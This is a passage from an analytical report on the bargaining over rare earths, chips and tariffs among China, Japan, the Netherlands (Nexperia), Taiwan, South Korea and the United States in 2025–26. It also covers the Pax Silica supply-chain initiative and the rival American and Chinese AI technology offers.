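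China's magnet exports have held up better than its metal exports. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, found that China shipped 33.2 million kilograms of magnets in the six months after Busan. That was more than in the same months of any of the previous four years, but shipments to the United States were lower than in any of them. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) put the American shortfall at 20% in July. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that metals and magnets differ because China encourages exports of finished products containing rare earths and holds back the raw materials, which keeps the profitable processing at home. If so, some of the pressure on Japan, which has its own magnet industry, may be industrial policy that would continue even if its quarrel with China ended.

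### The measures against Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan's military and for any purpose that would strengthen it. In February it blacklisted twenty Japanese companies and institutions. Officially, civilian buyers could still get licences, but China reportedly slowed or stopped approving them, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group. Until then Japan had been one of the few countries still receiving these metals.

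Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and its yttrium imports fell 74%. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Japanese customs figures, opens by applying the 82% fall to all of Japan's rare earths, which its own numbers don't support. Kern reports that only 4 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide reached Japan in September, against 51 tonnes a year before. Yttrium cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. By October Japan was months from running out of yttrium and had asked Washington to press Beijing.

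Takaichi has not withdrawn the remark, and her party won a large majority in a February election. Even a heavy and believable economic threat from China was unlikely to make her retract it, because a retraction would have been publicly humiliating and would have weakened Japan's position on a matter of war.

The effect on chip controls may be greater. Yttrium shortages hurt companies that supply Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, and the MATCH Act would require Japan to block those toolmakers' sales to China. The January ban was unrelated to chip tools, but Japanese officials now know how Beijing could retaliate if they comply with the act.

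### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes more than 100 billion small chips a year. These diodes, transistors and simple logic parts switch and regulate current, and many cost a few cents. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics firm, took over Nexperia in 2019, and the US government put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia makes its chips mainly in Germany and Britain and sends about 70% of them to Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut from the wafers and packaged.

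The 50 percent rule, published on 29 September 2025, would have put Nexperia under the same restrictions as its owner, Wingtech. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It let him block or reverse the company's decisions for a year. He cited serious management failures and a risk that technology and production would leave Europe. Within days, at the request of Nexperia's European managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. According to court papers released later, American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The Dutch government denied that it had acted at Washington's request.

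On 4 October China forbade Nexperia's Chinese plant and its subcontractors to export. Carmakers had weeks of stock at most, and approving even a cheap substitute part for a car takes months of testing. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America, and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at a plant. Honda expected the shortage to cost it about ¥150 billion ($1 billion) in profit, roughly half of Nexperia's annual sales.

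China put pressure on the Dutch government mainly through other countries' companies. Germany, Japan and the United States all had carmakers in trouble and no stake in who ran Nexperia, so they cared more about a quick settlement than a Dutch win. After the Busan meeting, the White House announced that shipments would resume, and China began exempting exports for civilian use. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, calling it a gesture of goodwill.

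Wingtech still didn't regain control of Nexperia, because the court's decisions were separate from the minister's and Karremans couldn't lift them. Like the orders that bind Schelling's negotiator, this limit on his authority protected the Dutch side, even after the government had given way. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management, which usually takes more than six months, and left Zhang suspended. By then the company had split in practice. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October, saying that the plant wasn't paying for them, and the Chinese side was looking for wafers in China. Each half was trying to replace the other, and the truce had not restored the old supply chain.

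Nexperia doesn't make AI chips, but an AI server contains hundreds of basic parts that manage its power, and a manufacturer can't ship a board with one missing. Advanced chips also cross borders between production and packaging, so a government that controls only the cheaper, later stage can stop the finished product, as China did with a Nexperia plant that made no wafers. China is adding factories for older kinds of chips faster than any other country, so it will probably be able to repeat the tactic with more products.

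### New suppliers

China's mineral controls worked when China asked for something Washington could easily give. The United States suspended the 50 percent rule, reduced tariffs and allowed exports of the H20 chip. The controls didn't prevent the remote-access rule or change Takaichi's mind. They have also weakened China's hold on the market, though the loss is easy to overstate.

The IEA reported in July that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia. But firms planned most of those plants before April 2025, and the Malaysian one belongs to Lynas, an Australian company that Japanese lenders rescued after China cut exports in 2010. Japan spent fifteen years reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%, and it still ran short of yttrium. Lynas doesn't expect to produce yttrium until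 2028, and USA Rare Earth has sent one customer samples from a demonstration plant. Trump said at a summit in Manila that the United States would catch up within ten months.

Washington has put $400 million into the miner MP Materials and $1.6 billion into USA Rare Earth. Homeland Security News Wire's *More Mines Don't Always Mean More Resilience* reports that rich countries' governments committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but that investment by the big mining companies fell by 9%. Private investors have good reason to hold back. Suppose a refinery costs 100 to build and would earn 200 over its life if Chinese supply stays tight, but only 40 if it returns to normal. It is worth building only if the chance of tight supply is above 37.5%. A Chinese government that wanted to prevent rival suppliers from emerging would restrict exports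 enough to frighten its customers, but relax the limits often enough to keep investors' estimate of that chance below the threshold.

*The rare-earth game* (The Business Times, 2026), by an economist at Bocconi University, argues that Beijing is doing roughly this. It notes that after the 2010 cuts users redesigned their products and prices came back down, and argues that the threat keeps its value only while China doesn't fully use it. This account fits the suspended October package well but fits yttrium badly, because a price 125 times the Chinese one strongly encourages new refineries. Gallium also fits badly, with a record price outside China of $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*.

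The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, predicted that China's leverage would peak during the one-year pause and then decline as plants elsewhere started up. The pause has ended, and shortages are worse in Japan and little better in the United States. The IEA expects all the production now planned outside China to meet well under a fifth of world demand for rare-earth magnets in 2035. Still, companies that have paid for a second supplier tend to keep it. Mint cites research on the 2018–19 trade war that found American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. At that pace, much of the switching that began in April 2025 won't appear in trade figures until 2028.

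## Taiwan and South Korea: bargaining power of the countries that make the chips

No buyer could quickly replace Taiwan's AI processors or South Korea's high-bandwidth memory. But both countries depend on American weapons and customers, which makes them more exposed than China. China could hold back yttrium without worrying about its own defence, because it doesn't rely on Japan or the United States for protection. Since 2025, Taiwan and South Korea have had to bargain over chips with the US government, which supplies their weapons.

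### Taiwan's threat against South Africa

Taiwan has rarely used its chips as an open threat. The clearest case grew out of a dispute with South Africa over Taiwan's representative office in Pretoria, the South African capital. South Africa let Taiwan keep an office there after breaking off diplomatic relations in the late 1990s. In 2024 South Africa told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it downgraded the office to a trade office. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure.

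On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's trade authorities announced that, starting in 60 days, exporters would need permission to ship 47 chip products to South Africa. Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan, explaining that South Africa had asked for talks. South Africa's foreign ministry had also pointed out that the country supplies platinum-group metals such as palladium, which chipmakers need.

The threat got South Africa to agree to talks, which was a minor concession. Restoring the office would have angered China, South Africa's largest trading partner, and the threatened damage was too small to justify that. South African firms buy few chips directly from Taiwan, since most arrive inside finished goods or through distributors elsewhere. Carrying out the threat might have hurt Taiwan more than South Africa, because foreign customers trust Taiwan to supply them whatever their governments do.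 The 60-day delay let Taiwan withdraw before risking that trust, which is probably why it accepted an offer of talks so quickly.

### The request for half of Taiwan's chips

Taiwan was itself facing a tariff threat at the time. In August 2025 Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on imported chips but spare companies that were building factories in the United States. The following month Lutnick, his commerce secretary, suggested Taiwan move half its chip production to America in return for "some kind of security guarantee", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). Cheng Li-chiun, the vice-premier who led Taiwan's negotiators, replied that Taiwan had no such plan and the subject had not come up in the talks.

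Taiwanese people speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for their chips deters China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to help if it does. If the United States could make enough chips at home, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan, so moving production to America under Lutnick's exchange would weaken the guarantee Taiwan received in return.

The two sides signed a narrower memorandum on 15 January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. The terms below come from the US Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* and the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

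| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies | at least $250 billion |
| Credit guarantees from Taiwan for further investment | at least $250 billion |
| General tariff on Taiwanese goods | 15%, including the normal duty, or the normal duty if higher |
| Chips a company may import free of any national-security tariff while it builds in the United States | up to 2.5 times the planned new capacity |
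| The same allowance once the new plant is complete | 1.5 times the new capacity |
| Taiwanese purchases of American energy, aircraft and power equipment, 2025–29 | $84.8 billion |

Under the import allowances, a company whose American plant is running must make at least 40% of its American sales locally to avoid the tariff entirely. Suppose a company builds a plant in Arizona that can make 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it may import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month without the tariff. Once the plant is running, the allowance drops to 30,000, so with the plant's output the company can still sell 50,000 in the United States untaxed, 40% of them American-made. A company that makes a smaller share locally would pay the tariff on some of its imports, though at a reduced rate. Lutnick's stated goal in January was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.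 The match may be a coincidence, and the formula covers only chips sold in America.

### What Taiwan kept back

Cheng told Washington that moving 40% of Taiwan's chip production to the United States was "impossible", according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026). She said Taiwanese firms would build abroad only after they had set up factories and shown they could mass-produce at home. She also said capacity in Taiwan would keep growing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026).

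The deal also lets companies decide how quickly to invest. Cheng said that the memorandum set no date for the $250 billion. She called the arrangement the "Taiwan model", in contrast to the investment promises of Japan and South Korea, because private firms invest according to their own plans and the government only guarantees loans. Focus Taiwan noted that it was unclear whether TSMC's earlier pledge of $165 billion counted towards the $250 billion.

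TSMC would have made some of these investments anyway. On the day of the memorandum its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company had brought forward its second Arizona factory from 2028 to late 2027 because American customers wanted it sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). In July TSMC added $100 billion, bringing its American total to $265 billion, with twelve factories and packaging plants. American officials credited the January deal (the US Commerce Department's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026)), but demand for AI chips is so far ahead of supply that they can't show how much of the money the deal brought in.

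Under its regulations on core technologies, Taiwan also kept a rule that TSMC may use abroad only processes at least two generations older than its newest, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwan plans to keep cutting-edge nodes close to home*. The industry calls this rule "N-2". When TSMC was starting 2-nanometre production in Taiwan, for example, its Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips.

The rule shifted during 2025. Early in the year, a Taiwanese official said that companies should decide for themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* treated this as the end of the restriction. That spring the legislature passed a law letting the economics ministry attach conditions to large foreign investments, and the premier spoke of a gap of only one generation, according to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*. By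 the end of the year officials were defending two generations again. Officials review the limit every year and describe it differently each time, so it constrains negotiators less than a fixed law would.

The ministry's power to approve investments may matter more. Han (2026), in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, reported that TSMC needed clearance from Taiwan's Department of Investment Review to invest the US$20 billion in its American subsidiary, and got it in July. Taiwan could slow later payments in a dispute, but refusing one would provoke Washington.

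### South Korea's agreement and Nvidia's chips

After Trump threatened South Korea with 25% tariffs, it agreed in July 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for a 15% rate. The two presidents settled the details in Gyeongju on 29 October. Korea would provide $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year. The American president chooses the projects for the cash portion. The total is nearly a fifth of Korea's annual output. Trump also backed Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

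Washington promised Korea chip tariff terms no worse than it might give any later partner whose chip trade was at least as large as Korea's, which in practice meant Taiwan. Korea could therefore benefit from Taiwan's stronger position without joining its talks or guessing what it might win. The text leaves unclear whether Korean companies would have to match Taiwanese companies' factories to get the same allowances, and American officials would surely argue that they would.

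Two days after the Gyeongju meeting, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea. Samsung, SK Group, the carmaker Hyundai and the government were each to get about 50,000, and the internet company Naver 60,000. The Koreans would pay for the chips, and Korean buyers face no American licence requirement, so Nvidia's main concession was to allocate them some of its limited supply. Korea didn't have to give Washington anything in return. Nvidia has a strong reason to keep the promise, because Samsung and SK Group make most of its high-bandwidth memory. If it sold them no chips, it could expect less help from them when memory ran short.

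### What the Supreme Court changed

In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff on South Korean goods back to 25% because the country's parliament had not yet passed the law needed for the investments. He could do this without notice because he was using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which he read as allowing tariffs at any rate on any country once he had declared an emergency.

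On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The vote was six to three, Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court stressed that the Constitution gives Congress the power to lay taxes and duties. Other laws still allowed tariffs under certain conditions.

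| Law | What has to come first | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | a serious balance-of-payments problem | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | a Commerce Department finding that imports of a product threaten national security | no cap on the rate |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | an investigation of a country's unfair practices by the trade representative | lapses after four years unless renewed |

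Trump immediately imposed a worldwide 10% tariff under Section 122. As its 150 days ran out in July, Section 301 tariffs on 60 economies replaced it, following an investigation into forced labour. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reported a 10% rate for some Taiwanese goods, below the 15% Taiwan had agreed to in February. Cheng warned in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) that the final rate would depend on a second investigation, into excess industrial capacity.

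The trade representative's office published that investigation's findings on 25 November. It proposed tariffs of 20% to 40% on 14 trading partners but said it intended to cap them at the rates in trade deals. Vietnam, which has no finished agreement, would pay 20% if it concludes one and up to 35% if it doesn't, according to CNA's *Asian economies respond to Trump's new tariffs*. None of the tariffs takes effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU are in the lowest band, 15% with no normal duty on top (*美232半導體關稅* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網).

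The ruling removed the threat of sudden tariffs. To punish a delay in a foreign parliament, a president now has to find a law that covers it and wait for an investigation, which gives the target time to lobby. But a tariff that follows a hearing is also more likely to survive in court, so a company planning a factory has more reason to expect it to last. Cheng told reporters that Washington was restoring the legal basis of its tariffs and not reopening the deals, according to Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane*. Taiwan accordingly kept its side of the bargain, while paying less than the agreed rate.

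The ruling hardly mattered for chips, since Trump had always planned to tax them under Section 232. The memorandum protects Taiwan's chips and other technology goods from Section 232 tariffs, and Taiwan's economics ministry calculates that these goods make up over 70% of the island's exports to the United States. The 15% rate covers little more than 20%. The larger part of what Taiwan gained from the deal was therefore still intact after February. Taiwan had promised $250 billion partly to secure this protection, but by 26 November 2026 the administration had announced no Section 232 chip tariffs apart from the 25% tariff on a narrow group of chips that includes the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

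### Korean factories in China

Washington has more leverage over Korean companies through export licences, which the ruling did not affect. Samsung makes about 40% of its NAND, the flash memory used for storage, in the Chinese city of Xian. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian, in a plant it bought from Intel. Both companies depend on American machines, and until the end of 2025 they had standing permission to import them. The Biden administration had granted it so that its controls on China would not hurt Korean firms.

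The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would revoke this permission, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". The companies now apply for licences each year. Officials said they would license enough equipment to keep the plants running, but didn't expect to approve equipment for expansion or newer technology. The 2026 licence for Dalian limits how much equipment can go in (The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*).

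An annual licence lets officials follow Schelling's advice to keep threats small, since they can approve nine machines out of ten and leave next year's approvals uncertain. The drawback is that companies buy early. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were increasing equipment spending in China through 2027 as their access to Western tools became less certain.

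The companies are also modernising their Chinese plants, despite the policy. Samsung plans to move Xian from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286, with output rising from 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 to 40,000 a month in December 2027. SK Hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more. Both say they are consulting Washington, but Reuters could not establish how many of the necessary licences they had, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. Either US officials are quietly more flexible than their stated policy, or the companies are assuming that they will be.

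SK Hynix has tried to trade investment in America for permission to expand in China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, wants a licence to put new machines into a half-empty building at Dalian, and has made its plan for two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, conditional on getting it. The plants would cost about $45 billion, and possibly $100 billion in time. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* reports that Kessler, the export-control chief, held to his position that no more American tools should go to China for expansion, but that the department had not formally refused. The Treasury, which would have to waive a separate limit on American investment in China, was waiting for the Commerce Department.

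SK Hynix argues that it needs the income from its Dalian plant to pay for its plans in New York. That is hard to accept from a company whose memory prices have risen so fast, although Solidigm is preparing to sell its own shares and may have to raise its own money. A better argument is that preventing Korean firms from upgrading helps their Chinese rivals. China's YMTC became the world's third-largest NAND maker in the second quarter of 2026, and sold 38.5% of the NAND in China, partly because its Korean rivals could not upgrade. Kessler can reply that machines sent to Dalian stay in China whoever owns the plant.

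A tax deadline strengthens Washington's bargaining position. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, notes that a tax credit expires at the end of the year. The credit is worth 35% of the cost of plants on which construction starts by then, or up to about $16 billion on a $45 billion project. Solidigm could break ground in December to secure the credit, but that would show it was willing to build without the licence.

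### What the memory shortage did

During the glut of 2022 and 2023, SK Hynix had a building in Dalian that it didn't need to fill, and Washington could have restricted the Korean plants with little harm to American buyers. NAND prices have risen sevenfold since mid-2023, and an analyst at TechInsights expects supply to stay tight for several years. Refusing Samsung's maintenance licences now would take storage away from American data centres, so a threat to do so is much less credible. A threat to block the plants' expansion is still credible because it wouldn't reduce anyone's current supply.

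The shortage has also weakened the threat of tariffs. In January 2026 American officials warned that chipmakers that didn't expand production in the United States could face duties of 100%, according to Outlook Business' *Taiwan Rejects US Push to Shift 40% of Chip Capacity to America*. If a memory chip sells for $100 worldwide and every factory is sold out, Samsung has no reason to accept less from an American customer, who would pay $200 with the tariff. In a glut, Samsung would cut its price to keep its factory busy, and so would bear some of the tax. The threat should therefore worry Korean chipmakers more once memory is cheap again, and they have to consider that when deciding on a factory that will run for twenty years.

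Most of the gains from the shortage have gone to the companies through higher prices. The Korean government can't easily use those gains as leverage, because it would have to order Samsung to turn away its best customers. It has benefited indirectly because Washington is reluctant to disturb supply.

### Does being indispensable give leverage?

*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) makes a common argument in its title, and people make it even more often about Taiwan. There is good evidence for it. Cheng rejected the demands for half and then for 40% of production, and Taiwan still got the 15% rate. Fifteen months after Trump announced his tariff on chips, he had not imposed most of it. A tariff on bare chips alone would miss most of the trade, because most chips arrive inside servers and phones. The United States imported only $11.9 billion of semiconductors directly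 from Taiwan in 2025, according to Automotive Logistics. A tariff that also covered servers would raise the cost of the American data centres that Trump wants companies to build.

All of these are things Washington has refrained from doing. Taiwan has not got the United States to do something it didn't already want to do, and the January and February fact sheets contain no security guarantee. Taiwan has also made a concession on exports to China. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled goods and make it a crime to ship them to China without permission, because of its commitments in the trade agreement (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the ministry plans to model its rules on the American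 foreign direct product rule. Taiwan has its own reasons to keep such chips from a country that threatens to invade it, so this was probably a smaller concession than the investment.

TSMC is even less able to refuse American demands, because it needs American tools and earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. When new American rules took effect on 19 November, it moved to halt some Chinese orders for chips of 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained American licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

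The bargaining formula shows why being indispensable doesn't by itself determine Taiwan's bargaining power. In the earlier example, with 100 to share and 20 for the United States and 10 for Taiwan without a deal, Taiwan gets 45. If the United States has no other source of chips, its outcome without a deal might fall from 20 to 0, which raises Taiwan's share to 55. But the United States is also Taiwan's strongest backer and biggest arms provider, according to Fortune (2025). If a breakdown in negotiations put that support at risk, Taiwan's outcome without a deal might fall to −20, which would lower its share to 40. The figures are invented, but they explain why Taiwan could threaten South Africa, which gives it no protection, but could not plausibly threaten to stop selling to Nvidia.

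If new factories in Arizona raised what the United States has without a deal from 0 to 30, Taiwan's share would drop by another 15, to 25. The American fallback depends on whether Arizona can supply American customers. In Focus Taiwan's *More TSMC investment in US would mean dual production hubs* (2026), the economist Liu Pei-chen thought that, with more investment, it nearly could. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, reports fears in Taiwan that Washington is trying to make the island expendable. Kung responds that TSMC has announced 16 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and that America will never have as many (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)), but the American fallback doesn't depend on matching that number.

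The two-generation rule offers less protection here than it seems to, because AI processors don't use the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process that TSMC already runs in Arizona, so the chips that matter most to Washington could be made in America even if Taiwan enforced the rule strictly. Taiwan would keep the research, many of the suppliers and, for now, most of the packaging. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the shield to stay strong until the end of the decade, according to MEXC.

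South Korea is giving up less leverage than Taiwan. SK Hynix is building a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana, but its proposed New York factories would make NAND, which American buyers can also get from Micron and others. The high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia depends on would still come mainly from Korea. Taiwan is moving production of the chips that make it indispensable, so it would do best to seek any lasting commitment from Washington, such as on arms deliveries, before the later Arizona plants open.

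## Pax Silica and competing offers of AI technology

Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and the Gulf states each negotiated alone with Washington. Since mid-2025 the United States has also tried to deal with many countries at once. It promotes ready-made packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers and has brought more than twenty governments into Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. China makes its own offers to many of the same countries, and several of them, especially India, deal with both sides.

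### The American export programme

Trump ordered the export programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, at the end of the 90 days his order allowed, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It is meant to get foreign governments and companies to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers reach them.

Under the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), a company that wants to propose a chip or a model has to join a consortium that covers five layers: hardware and cloud services, data tools, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. An American firm leads the consortium and files the proposal. The proposal must name at least one target market and the foreign competition there, but the consortium doesn't need a buyer yet.

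No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in China or majority-owned by Chinese interests, and the package can't include a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to run). Applicants must disclose Chinese-made hardware but don't automatically have to remove it. Officials presume that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and the memory comes mainly from South Korea, so some packages will probably fall short, but officials can approve them anyway. They can also let a foreign company supply the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country. A French buyer could get American chips with a French model, which should appeal to governments that want their own AI industry.

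An approved consortium gets help from American diplomats, referrals to federal lenders and priority review of its export licences. Approval does not guarantee a licence or a loan. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) suggests that faster licensing is especially attractive because the Commerce Department has reportedly had long backlogs and lost many staff.

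Industry submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department planned to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, which implied decisions on the last of them by late September. It named 33 consortia on 16 November, the same day it released the remote-access rule. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, since several lead more than one consortium. A second route opened on 30 November for consortia that form around a particular foreign deal and supply only the layers it needs.

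Selection for the programme doesn't come with a contract, and by early December apparently no sales had come from its catalogue. The large exports of 2026 were negotiated separately, as in the Qatar deal, which the US Commerce Department values at tens of billions of dollars.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made without it. The rules make that likely, because officials don't rank proposals, can approve any number of them, and accept packages for any country. The notice favours proposals in which American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, but the richest buyers, in Europe and the Gulf, were mostly going to choose American chips anyway. Trump also undercut the programme four days after the consortia were named, when he threatened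 to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which many of the packages will need.

### What the members of Pax Silica signed

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) lists its subjects as minerals, energy, manufacturing, chips, AI infrastructure and logistics. At the time, the State Department said the group would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure a country, and wasn't trying to isolate anyone, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

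| Date | Who signed |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, United Kingdom |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| June 2026 | European Commission, Germany, Greece, Netherlands; Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama due the same week |
| By August 2026 | 25 signatories in all |
| 15 November 2026 | Ten members sign a second text, the San Francisco Declaration |

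The founders' list follows ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank. VOA's list leaves out the United Kingdom. MeriTalk gives 12 January as the day Qatar signed, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported European countries joining. A separate, looser statement on the benefits of AI has 35 signatories, a count that is easy to confuse with Pax Silica's.

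The December declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. Its most important passage for export controls refers to cooperation in enforcing members' "respective policies" on sensitive technology, wording that the November text repeats. Each government goes on enforcing its own rules, so a member whose law allows a sale to China can still let it proceed.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the San Francisco Declaration in full. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The signers declared a "common understanding" of the need to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks, and sensitive technology that a hostile actor could use to gain a military advantage or "undue economic leverage" over them. The definition of sensitive technology includes the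 materials and machines needed to make it, and is wide enough to cover yttrium refining as well as processors. The signers also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects such as security and supply-chain hubs.

The Pax Silica text doesn't require anyone to refuse a sale, and it has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Some press accounts make it sound firmer. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* says that it commits the signers to stronger safeguards against theft and illegal transfer, where the text calls protection "a shared endeavor". Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was on the list of signers. Helberg expected the Dutch, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

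### What China offers

Huawei's AI hardware is China's best-known offer, but the company has had very little to export. When Kessler gave Congress his low estimate of Huawei's output in June 2025, he added that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. Bloomberg reported the next month that Huawei was offering low thousands of an older Ascend chip to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and had not completed any sales. The Huawei system that a Malaysian minister announced and her office disowned was to have 3,000 chips. That is 1% of the number Washington has promised Qatar, and Huawei's chips are weaker. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reports that Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, but gives no quantities. That could be true even if Huawei exports hardly any AI chips, because much of its business abroad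 is in telecoms equipment and ordinary cloud services.

Chinese cloud companies are also building abroad. In September 2025 Alibaba announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in several countries where it already had some. These sites can store files and run websites without advanced chips, but to train or run large AI models Alibaba would need either Nvidia's best processors, which require an American licence, or Chinese ones, which are scarce in China. Renting Nvidia chips from others used to be a way around this, but the November rule now limits it.

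China's open-weight models have spread much further. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at just under 16%. Downloads are a rough measure, since one person may download a model many times and never use it. Governments also use these models. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a few weeks later Singapore became a founding member of Pax Silica.

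These offers affect a country's bargaining position differently. An undelivered Huawei system is an outside option, but so far a worse one than what Washington already offers. A downloaded model can't be withdrawn and keeps working whatever happens in the talks, so it raises the country's disagreement payoff. The model still needs chips to run on, so a country with Qwen can resist American pressure over models much better than pressure over processors. Barring Chinese models from the American packages doesn't change this, because a buyer could install Qwen on the same servers later.

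China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it again at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. The proposal is aimed at developing countries that have little say in how AI develops. China offers them a seat and shared training, which cost it little, but no computing power. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made the same appeal, saying that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's words.

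### India deals with both

India has had easy access to American chips for most of this period. In 2018 Washington put it in the same export group as close American partners, so Indian buyers needed no licence under the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. The Diffusion Rule would have changed that by putting India in the middle tier, with a quota of about 50,000 H100s.

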